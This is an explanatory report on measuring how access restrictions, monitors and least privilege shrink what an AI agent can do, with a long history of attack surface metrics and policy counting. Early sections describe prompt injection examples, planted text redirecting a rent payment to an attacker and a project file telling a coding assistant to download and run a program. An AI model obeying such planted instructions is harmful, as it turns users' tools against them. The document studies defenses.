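# Measuring how much access restrictions shrink the behavior a safety analysis of an AI agent must cover

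## What is the behavior space of an AI agent, and how do access limits shrink it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, uses software tools to work toward a goal. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Through its tools an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file, run code or pay a bill, so its mistakes have consequences that a chatbot's do not. A safety analysis examines what an agent could do with the access it has, and whether any of that would be unacceptable.

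Security engineers have recommended narrow access since the 1970s, and there is little doubt that giving an agent less access leaves less to analyze. How much less depends on what the analyst counts. Removing three quarters of an agent's tools can shrink the analysis by a factor of four, thirty thousand or a million.

An agent that handles mail and files for an office worker can illustrate most of the definitions. It has ten mail tools (search, read, send, reply, forward, delete, archive, label, create a filter, save an attachment) and ten file tools (list, search, read, write, rename, move, copy, delete, share, change access rights). Its user asks it to find the March budget and send the totals to the firm's accountant.

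### Actions, permissions and the monitor

An *action* is one tool call with its arguments, so sending the totals to the accountant and sending them to a stranger are different actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the definition includes arguments, using a banking task from AgentDojo, a test suite for agent security. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires a call that sets scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice asking for a call to the same tool that redirects payment 6 to the attacker's account. Planting instructions in content that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. A rule based only on tool names has to allow both calls or block both.

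The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take at a given step. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a survey of 177,436 publicly available agent tools, holds that an agent's tools define its action space. The survey separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones that control a browser or run arbitrary code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that using a tool's operations also depends on the authority the agent holds. A *permission* is a rule that lets the agent perform a kind of action on a kind of resource, such as reading files in the Budgets folder. If the file permission is narrowed from the whole disk to that folder, the agent keeps all twenty tools but can no longer open most of the files.

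Actions add up over time. *ProbGuard* (2025) models a run of an agent as a trajectory,

v₀ –a₁→ v₁ –a₂→ v₂ …

where each v is a state of the agent and its surroundings and each a is an action. The *behavior space* is the set of all action sequences the agent could carry out in its environment, with the states they lead to. *Reach* is wider still: it takes in whatever the agent can bring about by combining permissions and by influencing other programs, agents or people. The mail agent cannot pay an invoice, but it can write to somebody who can.

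*Least privilege* is the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task needs. It dates to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). For the budget task, the agent would be allowed only to read one folder and write to one address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. In practice, a phone app gets its own part of the file system, whereas an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025).

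The bluntest way to enforce an access limit is to withhold the credential. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however cleverly the agent reasons. A finer method is to use a *reference monitor*, which checks every action before it runs and which the agent cannot bypass or alter. Checking every access is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, listed as "complete mediation" in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*.

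Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built such a monitor in *Agenra* and tested it on an agent that mails reports. Before a message goes out, the monitor compares the actual recipient with the address from a designated directory lookup, checks that the body came from an approved redaction step, and counts the attempt against a quota of one. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), too, the model proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it, and the decision can depend on earlier actions or on what the user has been shown. Because these decisions depend on what has already happened, the action space can change from one step to the next.

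### Why the analysis can leave the model out

A language model's next choice depends on its training, on everything in its input and often on chance, so nobody can list in advance what it will do with every possible email. Analysts usually assume instead that the agent may choose any permitted action at any step, and then prove a property of all the behavior the permissions allow.

Let R be the set of runs the agent would produce under any input, and let P be the set of runs the permissions allow. If every run in R is also in P, and no run in P does the forbidden thing, then no run in R does it either. P is an *over-approximation* of R, meaning that it contains every real behavior and usually many that will never occur. Suppose the monitor lets a mail agent send only to addresses inside the firm, and sending mail is the agent's only way to pass anything out. Every message in every permitted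 run has passed that check, so none goes outside. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if a newer model replaces the current one.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, a preprint from a consulting firm, states the assumption in its strongest form, treating the model as an adversary that may emit any tool call the interface can express. Prompt injection is the reason to accept this assumption even for a model that behaves well nearly all the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They give the example of a coding assistant that copies a project from the web and finds a line in the project's description file telling AI systems to download and run a program.

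The drawback is false alarms. If the mail agent may read every file and write to anyone in the firm, then P contains a run in which it sends the payroll to an intern. The analysis has to flag that run even if no model would ever produce it. The operator can tighten the permissions until P no longer contains the run, or argue separately that the model would not produce it, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

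The analysis also depends on R lying inside P. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues list the assumptions Agenra relies on: tools have only the effects they declare, every send and write passes through the monitor, the agent cannot change the policy or issue approvals, and calls come one at a time. In one test, they registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. When the analysis also simulates what tools return, the simulation must include every possible result, including failures.

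*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) argues that predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action on an arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem, since no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand. The comparison fits an agent that can run forever, but an agent with a limit on its calls and tools that always return is guaranteed to stop. More importantly, over-approximation works out what the permissions allow, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

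Part of the objection still holds. The same source notes that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. A proof about permitted actions cannot distinguish these uses unless the rules do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It proves that no model output can cause a denied action to run, and describes this as a guarantee about authorization, not about the model's behavior.

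### Counting sequences

If the analysis must cover everything the permissions allow, the size of that set matters. A first measure of its size is the number of possible sequences of tool names. With 20 tools and 10 calls, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 1.0 × 10¹³. Restricting the mail agent to five tools (search mail, read a message, send a message, list files and read a file) leaves 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. That is a reduction by a factor of 4¹⁰, or a little over a million.

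Counting only tool names ignores the arguments passed to each tool. Suppose each call also takes one of 1,000 argument values, such as files or addresses. The agent then has 20 × 1,000 possible actions at each step, which gives 20,000¹⁰ sequences. Permissions that cut the 1,000 values to 10 shrink the space by a factor of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰, far more than removing 15 tools did.

| Tools | Argument values per call | Sequences of 10 calls | Times smaller than the first row |
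|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁴³ | – |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9.8 × 10³⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

An agent with *t* tools, each with *a* possible argument values, can make (*t* × *a*)ⁿ different sequences of *n* calls. Because *n* is the exponent, a reduction factor means little without the length of the sequence. Removing 15 of 20 tools shrinks the space by a factor of about a million over 10 calls and about a trillion (2⁴⁰) over 20 calls, though the agent loses the same access in both cases. Capping the number of calls is a powerful restriction for the same reason. Halving the limit from 10 calls to 5 while keeping all 20 tools cuts the number of tool-name sequences from 20¹⁰ to 20⁵. This is a factor of 3.2 million, which is more than removing 15 tools achieves over 10 calls.

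The figure of 1,000 values is low, since the body of an email can be any text. Analysts make the number of sequences manageable by grouping calls. Metere reduces each call to the kind of capability it uses, such as network access or file reading, and adds one symbol for anything undeclared. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are at most 11⁸ (about 2.1 × 10⁸) sequences, few enough for a computer to enumerate. However, in this count a message to the accountant and a message to a stranger are the same event, so it can support a claim about which capabilities the agent uses but not about who receives the budget.

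Counting tool names can fail completely. An agent whose only tool runs arbitrary code has exactly one sequence of ten tool names.

### Counting states

Many safety questions concern where the agent ends up and not the order in which it got there. Has a confidential file left the firm? Is the archive gone? For these the analyst can count states. Suppose that each tool does nothing except set a flag of its own, which then stays set. A state is a record of which flags are on. Twenty tools give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and five tools give 2⁵ = 32. (That 2²⁰ also turned up as a reduction factor is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

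When we count states instead of sequences of ten calls, removing 15 tools shrinks the space by a factor of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 instead of over a million. There are also far fewer states than sequences to begin with, because an agent that sets the same flags in a different order ends up in the same state. An agent that stops after 10 calls can set at most 10 flags, so it can reach only 616,666 of the million or so states.

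If a tool sets the same flag whatever its argument, cutting the allowed argument values from 1,000 to 10 removes no states, even though the same cut reduced the number of sequences by a factor of 10²⁰. If each combination of tool and argument has its own flag, the cut reduces the number of flags from 20,000 to 200, and the number of states from 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things about the same agent. A claim that a restriction "shrinks the behavior space by 99 percent" is therefore meaningless unless its author says what the space consists of.

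Some rules depend on the order of events, which a state may not record. To check a rule such as "the user must approve before the message goes out", the state must include a record of the approval. Each yes-or-no fact added this way doubles the number of possible states, and thirty such facts give over a billion. This is *state explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of states to check as components, variables or steps are added.

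Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues saw this growth when they searched the possible runs of their six-tool report agent. Searching sequences of up to six events took 66,575 steps and under a second. Allowing eight events took 12,334,711 steps, about 185 times as many, and two and a half minutes. Their search follows each history separately, without merging any, so its work grows with the number of sequences. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) put the limit of current verifiers at plans of 5 to 30 actions, compared with 50 to 500 or more for agents that write software or browse the web freely.

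### Size, danger and complete checking

The remaining behavior space raises three separate questions: how large it is, how dangerous it is, and whether anyone can check it completely. A restriction can do well on one and badly on another.

The number of action sequences available to an agent does not measure how dangerous it is. Removing the five-tool mail agent's tool for listing files cuts the number of ten-call sequences from 5¹⁰ to 4¹⁰, a factor of about 9.3, and inconveniences the user. Removing its tool for sending messages cuts the number by the same factor, but also closes the agent's only direct way of sending a file outside the organization and makes the budget task impossible. Stein makes the general point that a large action space does not itself constitute harm. Attack-surface scores, which engineers first developed for ordinary software, are meant to account for danger by weighting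 some entry points more than others. For agents, Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by whether its effect can be undone and how far it spreads, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Such *severity weighting* brings the number closer to what a user would care about, but the weights are a judgment, including the choice to count an irreversible payment as 27 times as bad as an unnecessary read.

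The size of the behavior space also does not determine whether it can be checked completely. The rule that mail may go only to addresses inside the firm holds for an unlimited number of possible message bodies, because the monitor never needs to look at the body. The agent with a single code-running tool has the shortest possible tool list, but without further restrictions, analyzing it involves questions about programs that no algorithm can answer in general.

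## Did counting attack surface predict vulnerabilities in ordinary software?

Engineers have scored the attack surface of ordinary software since 2003. Operating systems and servers have long public records of *vulnerabilities*, the errors and weaknesses that attackers exploit, so anyone can check whether software with a lower score had fewer of them. The evidence that it did is thin for weighted totals, the best-known kind of score, and some of it suggests the opposite. A simpler method has done better. It involves identifying the code an outsider can reach, then checking how many known vulnerabilities that code contains.

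### Counting the ways into Windows

The first attack surface score came from an effort at Microsoft to find out how much more secure the version of Windows in development was than the one on sale. Nobody knew how to answer that, so Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, asked an easier question: how many features could an attacker try, whether or not any of them had a flaw? He reasoned that nobody can predict which feature will turn out to be flawed, but attackers cannot exploit one that isn't running.

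Howard's group studied how attacks had got in through old Windows vulnerabilities and listed 17 "attack vectors". These include open sockets (points where a program listens for network connections), services (programs that run in the background), services running as SYSTEM (an account with full control of the machine), guest accounts, and files that any user can change. Each vector has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Adding the weights of everything present on a machine gives its *relative attack surface quotient*.

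| Version of Windows | Score |
|---|---|
| NT 4 | 316.9 |
| NT 4 with Option Pack | 597.9 |
| 2000 | 348.9 |
| XP | 189.5 |
| XP with firewall on | 124.4 |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Server 2003 with web server | 188.8 |

Windows Server 2003's attack surface score was half that of Windows 2000. On NT 4, the Option Pack, which included Microsoft's web server, IIS, added 281 points. On Server 2003, IIS added about 15, and Howard credited the team that had redesigned it.

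Howard, Pincus and Wing published the weights in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* and added three vectors for scripting in the browser and the mail program. An open socket counts 1.0. A service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A default service with administrator rights and one open socket therefore adds 3.1 points. A key in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, counts 0.4 if everyone can change it. Eight such keys add 3.2 points, more than the service, although Howard calls that kind of service a prime candidate for attack and says such a key is nowhere near as bad.

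Howard and colleagues also gave the score a theory, based on a system's behavior space, the set of all its possible runs. In this theory, a vulnerability is a difference between the runs the system can produce and the runs its designers intended. One of their examples is a flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. The component is meant only to display an embedded object, but because of a missing check, an object longer than 512 bytes can make it run code hidden in the object. An attacker can reach this flaw in two ways, by delivering the object through a web page or through an email.

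The attack surface score counts ways into Windows because nobody can list every unintended way Windows could run. The score measures exposure, and it can track the number of exploitable flaws only if those flaws are spread fairly evenly across the items it counts.

Howard and colleagues checked the score against two worms of 2001, Code Red and Nimda, which spread from machine to machine without human help. NT 4 machines were at far greater risk with the web server than without it, which is consistent with their scores. Windows 2000 shipped with the web server switched on, and many of its victims did not know they were running it. The group also measured machines after applying Microsoft's security checklists. The score of NT 4 with the web server fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Code Red did not affect machines set up according to the checklists.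 Howard's own figure for Windows 2000 was 348.9, higher than the group's 342.2 even though he counted three fewer vectors, so the measurement is somewhat imprecise.

These results are consistent with the score within each Windows version but not across versions, although the paper presents them as consistent. A locked-down NT 4 machine scored 395.4 and was safe from Code Red, while a default Windows 2000 machine scored only 342.2 and was vulnerable. The worm got in through a single flaw in an indexing component of the web server. Removing that component blocks the worm but changes the total by only about a point, because the total gives no extra weight to the component the worm exploits.

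Howard and colleagues were wary of the total score. With equal weights, a system with *N* open sockets and no guest accounts gets the same score as one with *N* guest accounts and no open sockets, though the two are exposed to quite different attacks. They write that adding sockets to accounts "does not 'type check'", meaning that the sum mixes units. They advise comparing versions one vector at a time, and never comparing Windows with Linux, because both the vectors and the likely attackers differ.

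Simple addition also ignores how features combine. Suppose one of a machine's two services has administrator rights and one has an open socket. The total is the same whether one service has both features or each has one, but a stranger on the network can reach a program with full control only if one service has both.

Another weakness, Howard pointed out, is that a developer can lower the score by routing many functions through one entry point, which then counts once. He hoped engineers would not do this. The agent described earlier has the same problem even if nobody was trying to lower its score, because its only tool counts once but can run arbitrary code.

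### Dividing damage by effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Howard's co-author Jeannette Wing tried to replace the hand-made list of vectors with a definition that would fit any program. Their paper with colleagues, *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, applied the definition to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs that serve files over a network and have under 30,000 lines of code each.

On their account, an attacker either sends data into a system or gets data out of it, and needs three kinds of resource. *Methods* are the program's functions. *Channels* are its connections, such as sockets. *Data* are stored items, such as files, that both the program and an attacker might read or write. A function that receives data from outside is an *entry point*, and one that sends data out is an *exit point*. A function that reads a configuration file is a direct entry point, and a function that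 it passes the contents to is an indirect one. The attack surface consists of the set *M* of entry and exit points, the set *C* of channels and the set *I* of untrusted data items.

Each resource counts for its *damage potential* divided by the *effort* an attacker needs to use it. For a function, damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type. Effort always depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The result is three separate sums:

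⟨ Σ damage/effort over *M*, Σ damage/effort over *C*, Σ damage/effort over *I* ⟩

Manadhata and colleagues found the entry and exit points by looking for functions that call standard library routines for input and output. They worked out each function's privilege and access level from the places in the code where the program changes its privilege or checks a password. They found the channels and files by watching the programs run. They had no tool to trace data from one function to the next, so they left out the indirect entry and exit points, which makes their totals too low by an unknown amount.

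The method ranks privileges without fixing their numerical values. Root, the all-powerful account on Unix systems, ranks above ProFTPD's special account, which ranks above an ordinary logged-in user. Access rights have a similar ranking, with strangers at the bottom because they need no effort. Suppose root is worth 5, the special account 4, a logged-in user 3 and a stranger 1. Each function counts as its privilege value divided by its access value, so a function that runs as root and is open to strangers counts 5/1 = 5. If the same function requires a login, it counts 5/3, or about 1.7. A function that runs with a logged-in user's privilege and requires a login counts 3/3 = 1.

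The published counts are enough to calculate the totals for both programs. The table gives two totals for each, one using the values 5, 4, 3 and 1, and one using 2 instead of 3 for a logged-in user.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct entry and exit points, unweighted | 107 | 119 |
| Methods total, logged-in user worth 3 | 322.0 | 392.3 |
| Methods total, logged-in user worth 2 | 349.5 | 346.5 |
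| Channels | 1 | 1 |
| File access levels, unweighted | 42 | 44 |
| Data total, logged-in user worth 3 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Data total, logged-in user worth 2 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

With the first set of values, ProFTPD is more secure in its methods, Wu-FTPD is more secure in its data, and the two are equal in channels, as Manadhata and colleagues report. The second set reverses both differences, yet it also follows every ranking in the paper, and the method gives no reason to prefer 3 over 2. An analyst who uses such a score to choose between two similar programs should therefore try several sets of values before relying on the result.

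Manadhata and colleagues compared their measurements with the number of vulnerability reports for each program and called this a partial validation, which overstates the evidence. They compared only two programs, and the metric gives one a lower total for methods and the other a lower total for data, so whichever program had more reports, one of the totals would agree. Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011) added three exploratory studies, including a survey of system administrators and an analysis of Microsoft security bulletins. Such studies can show that experts care about privilege and access rights, and that these matter to how severe a flaw is, but they do not show that a program with a lower total has fewer flaws.

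### Taking code away

Other studies measure the effect of removing functionality from software. They usually start with a program or system that does more than its users need, remove the excess, and check which known flaws disappear.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a natural place to reduce attack surface, because a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine and because distributors ship it with support for almost everything. It has more than 11,000 configuration options, too many to set by hand. Kurmus and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, automated the configuration. They ran a server under its normal workload, recorded which parts of the kernel it used, and built a new kernel with only the options those parts require. They measured attack surface by tracing function calls from the points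 an attacker can reach and sizing the reachable code by measures such as lines of code. For realistic server workloads, the new kernel's attack surface was about 50 to 85 percent smaller.

Filtering has a similar effect without rebuilding the kernel. Programs ask the kernel for services through *system calls*, such as the call to open a file, and Linux can refuse any call that is not on a program's list. *Confine* (Ghavamnia et al., 2020) generates these lists for containers, which are packages that bundle an application with everything it needs to run. It analyzes the code in a container to find every system call the container might need, then blocks the rest. It blocked at least 145 of 326 calls in more than half of the 150 public containers tested. The blocked calls gave access to 51 kernel vulnerabilities that were already public.

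*Debloating* removes unneeded code from an application. In *Less is More*, Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) used four popular web applications the way ordinary users would, recorded which code ran on the server, and deleted the code that had not run. The applications still worked and were up to 46 percent smaller. The deleted code contained tens of past vulnerabilities.

These results are more solid than a weighted total because they don't require deciding how many registry keys are worth one socket. They depend only on whether an attacker can still reach the code containing each known flaw. But counting the flaws removed doesn't measure how many attacks are prevented, since an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Suppose a system has 20 reachable flaws and a given attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of being able to exploit each. The attacker succeeds with probability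 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Removing half the flaws lowers this to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, a relative reduction of about a quarter.

The kernel and web-application studies also rely on a recording of normal use. If a legitimate task needs something that was not used during the recording, the trimmed system will withhold it and the task will fail. This is called under-granting, and a reduction percentage does not show it.

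### Lower numbers without more safety

Some debloating studies report a different number, the count of *gadgets* left in a program. A gadget is a short run of existing instructions that ends by jumping to an address the attacker can control. Modern systems make it hard for attackers to insert new code, so they chain gadgets together to make a program do things its developers never programmed it to do. Fewer gadgets would seem to mean fewer possible chains.

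Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, tested that idea on debloated programs and found that debloating could remove a large share of the gadgets without limiting an attacker's ability to build an exploit. Suppose an attack needs four kinds of gadget and a program contains a thousand gadgets. Deleting 700 of them would not prevent that attack as long as one of each kind remains.

In some of Brown and Pande's cases, debloating made things worse by introducing new gadgets useful to an attacker. Removing source code changes the compiled machine code, and on common processors an attacker can make execution start in the middle of an instruction, so that the processor runs a different one. The net change in the number of gadgets hides these additions. Brown and Pande proposed judging the remaining gadgets by what an attacker can do with them.

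Scores can also fall when a system loses a defense. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. Under Howard's weights, a virus scanner that runs by default with administrator rights adds 2.1 points, the same as a fax service with those rights, so uninstalling either one lowers the score equally. A defense lowers the score only by closing something the score counts. Switching on the Windows XP firewall, for example, lowered it by about a third.

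An analyst can build protection into the formula. Tamimi, Oksuz, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, did so for the computers that control power grids. They score the exposure of a running program as

exposure = *M* / (1 + *t*)

where *M* is the number of its functions and *t* is how many of five protections it has, among them a scrambled memory layout and a ban on executing data as code. They then multiply exposure by the harm an attacker could do with the data the program can access, for instance in megawatts of lost electricity. A program with 120 functions and all five protections has an exposure of 20. Stripping out all five raises it to 120, so removing a defense no longer looks like progress. The formula has odd consequences of its own, however. It treats the first protection as worth a halving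 of the program's size, whichever of the five it is, and the fifth as worth a cut of only a sixth.

Pendleton and colleagues discuss a proposal to measure only the *exercised* attack surface, the portion that has been used in actual attacks. This measure relies on field data instead of an engineer's guesses, and it excludes the many openings that attackers have never used. Pendleton and colleagues argue that it is better suited to studying past incidents than to predicting future ones, because attackers may later use an opening they have ignored so far. A newly installed system would have an exercised surface of zero. The original case for reducing attack surface was that nobody can foresee the next attack, and that reasoning favors closing unused openings first.

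### Where the known flaws were

Records of ordinary use turn out to be more informative than records of attacks. When a program crashes, the system can save a *stack trace*, a list of the functions active at that moment. If a user's action caused the crash, those functions were probably handling input from outside. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) treats all code that appears in such traces as the attack surface. This leaves out code that can't be reached, such as installation routines that stay on the machine but never run again.

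On Windows 8, the traces placed 48.4 percent of binaries (files of compiled code) in the approximated attack surface, and those binaries contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities. Per binary, known vulnerabilities were roughly 19 times as common inside the approximated attack surface as outside it.

Of the methods covered here, using traces to sort code into exposed and unexposed has the best support from vulnerability data. The data show that exposure helps indicate where flaws are, an assumption that the weighted totals rely on but don't establish. Unlike those totals, this method doesn't involve assigning points. Removing an exposed binary is likely to remove more flaws than removing an unexposed one, though the result doesn't measure how much risk falls.

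Part of the 19-fold difference may come from how researchers look for vulnerabilities. They often feed programs malformed input until something crashes, so they may miss flaws in code that doesn't crash. The exposed set is also a coarse guide because it includes half of Windows. The same study's statistical models for identifying vulnerable binaries found 7 percent of them when applied to the whole system and 10 percent when restricted to the exposed half.

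Another problem with scores built on lists is that the lists are short. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) worked back from flaws to the attack surface. They read 810 published vulnerability reports and 634 entries from a catalog of common software weaknesses, and for each they asked where an attacker gets in, what the attacker is after and what mechanism connects the two. In one report, the entry point is a command that carries packed data, the target is the program's working memory, and the mechanism is the step that unpacks the data.

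Moshtari and colleagues found 254 components of attack surface that earlier work had not described. Earlier studies had covered 6.7 percent of the components on their list at the level of source code, and at most 50 percent of the mechanisms of network attacks. These percentages depend on how finely the components are divided, and the list includes targets and mechanisms that Howard did not try to count. But it also includes nearly everything on the older lists, so those were incomplete rather than wrong. A component missing from a list adds nothing to the score, however dangerous it is, so moving a function from a listed component to an unlisted one lowers the score.

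## Can the requests that an access policy allows be counted exactly?

The requests that an access policy allows can be counted exactly if the analyst limits how long names can be. A policy either allows or denies every possible request, so counting the allowed ones requires no list of dangerous features and no weights, which were the weak points of attack surface scores. However, the count depends mostly on how many names could fit the policy's patterns, including names of files that don't exist. Counts of things that do exist are more useful. For example, Amazon counts internet addresses to help decide whether a customer's policy makes data public.

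### How a policy becomes a number

The method comes from cloud computing, where customers rent storage and machines from companies such as Amazon and write policies to control who can use them. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a request by its *principal* (who is asking), its *action*, its *resource* (what the action is applied to) and its *environment* (circumstances such as the network address it comes from). In Amazon's policies an "action" is only a kind of operation, such as reading a stored file, so an agent's action, meaning a tool call with its arguments, corresponds to a whole request.

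A policy is a set of rules that each allow or deny certain combinations of these four things. It grants a request if at least one allow rule matches and no deny rule does. Written as a logical formula, with A for the allow rules and D for the deny rules, the policy is

(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Each rule is a set of conditions on the four fields, joined by "and". A request makes the formula true exactly when the policy allows it, so the policy's *permissiveness*, the number of distinct requests it allows, equals the number of solutions to the formula. Computing that number is called *model counting*. Most policy analysis tools answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether one policy allows anything that another forbids. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) puts Amazon's tool Zelkova in that group and lists Quacky, an open-source tool by Eiers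 and colleagues, as the one that counts allowed requests.

Quacky translates a policy into a formula and passes it to the model counter ABC. ABC turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram in which each character of a name leads from one point to the next. Every route to an accepting point spells out one solution to the formula, and ABC counts these routes without listing them.

One of the group's tests is small enough to check by hand. A policy allows two actions on two resources, whose names start with the same 13-character prefix and end in "foo*" and "bar". The asterisk is a *wildcard*, which matches any string, including an empty one. If names can have at most 16 characters, the wildcard can match only the empty string, and the policy allows 2 × 2 = 4 requests. If the limit is 17, "foo" can end the name or be followed by any one of 256 characters, which gives 257 names. Adding "bar"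 makes 258, and two actions on each make 516 requests. With a limit of 18 the count is 131,588, with 21 it is 2.2 × 10¹², and with no limit it is infinite.

A standard solver that finds solutions one at a time took 17 seconds to find the 516 requests. At the 18-character limit, it had found only 3,446 of the 131,588 requests after the full 20 minutes allowed. Quacky finished every case up to 21 characters within a second.

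### All storage, one bucket, two objects

An attacker who broke into a server at Capital One, an American bank, gained a role with broad access to the bank's cloud storage, then listed the storage containers, or *buckets*, and downloaded their contents. The bank's policy isn't public, so Eiers and colleagues modeled it as a simple policy that allows listing and reading on every resource. They compared this model with two narrower policies, one limited to a bucket named "firewall" and the other to two stored files, or *objects*, in that bucket. They assumed that names have at most 20 characters, drawn from a set of 66 letters, digits and punctuation marks.

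| What the policy covers | Resource names it allows |
|---|---|
| All storage | 2.50 × 10³⁶ |
| The "firewall" bucket | 1.05 × 10²⁰ |
| Two objects in the bucket | 3 (the bucket itself and the two objects) |

They report that the first policy allows reading on 2.50 × 10³⁶ more resources than the second, and the second on 1.05 × 10²⁰ more than the third. The first difference is practically the whole count for all storage, because subtracting 10²⁰ from 10³⁶ doesn't change the reported digits. The first policy allows reading on about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ times as many resources as the second.

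That ratio comes from the length of the bucket's name. Every name in the bucket starts with "firewall/", and fixing those nine characters, each of which could otherwise take 66 values, shrinks the count by a factor of 66⁹, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶. If the bank had named the same bucket "web", the prefix would have four characters and the factor would be 66⁴, about 19 million. The same restriction on the same data would then look a billion times weaker. Raising the length limit from 20 to 30 characters multiplies both counts by 66¹⁰, about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, so the ratio stays the same.

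Large counts can still expose a mistake. In another example, a user wanted to open a bucket to a few specific people, and the suggested policy listed two full user IDs and a third entry ending in a wildcard. Quacky reported that the policy allowed 8.39 × 10¹⁰ IDs, but only 2 without the wildcard entry. Someone who expects a handful of users can tell from a count of 84 billion that the policy is broader than intended, even without interpreting the number precisely.

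### Removing the dangerous action

In December 2021, Amazon changed the policy that gives its automated support systems access to customers' accounts. The new version accidentally included the action that reads the contents of stored objects. A bot that tracks policy changes published the difference, users objected, and Amazon removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests allowed by simplified forms of all three versions of the policy, with resource names of up to 100 characters.

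| Version | Actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the change | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| With reading removed | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They write that the reading action increases permissiveness "by almost an order of magnitude", or nearly tenfold, but their figures show an increase of about 25 percent, from 1.78 to 2.22. Removing the action that caused the alarm cut the count by only about a fifth. Although the correction dealt with what users had objected to, the corrected policy still allows about 4 × 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original.

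The example does show that counting requests reveals differences that counting actions misses. Removing a harmless action that describes a job also leaves 46 actions, but the number of requests stays at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, because some actions apply to far more resources than others. The figures are consistent with five actions contributing about 4.4 × 10²⁰⁴ requests each and the other 42 contributing a negligible number. Reading an object's contents would be one of the five. Another would be checking whether an object is under a legal hold, which the corrected policy still allows. Both apply to every object, so they add the same number of requests, although only reading the contents leaks the data.

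Exact counting removes the arbitrary weights of an attack surface score by giving every request a weight of one, which is a poor choice when requests differ in severity. Exact counting also treats requests separately, even though some, such as a request that edits a policy, can give their sender further permissions.

### Possible names and real ones

These numbers depend most on the space of possible names. Eiers and colleagues reduce that space by adding facts about the cloud service to the formula: which actions are valid, which kinds of resource each action applies to, and rules such as the 3-to-63-character limit on bucket names. Without these facts, the count is an over-approximation because it includes requests the service would never recognize.

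Adding the facts can change the count enormously. Microsoft's cloud has standard roles for reading, contributing to and owning stored data. Without the facts, Quacky counted about 2¹⁴¹⁰ requests for the reader role and 2²⁹⁴⁴ for the owner role. With them, it counted 2⁸⁰⁶·⁵⁷ and 2⁸¹⁰·⁰³, so the owner role is only about 11 times as permissive as the reader role. The contributor role is about five times as permissive as the reader role. One would expect such small whole-number ratios if the roles cover the same resources and differ mainly in how many actions they allow. One of the 41 Amazon policies in the study seemed to permit some requests, but with the facts added, Quacky found that none of them was valid.

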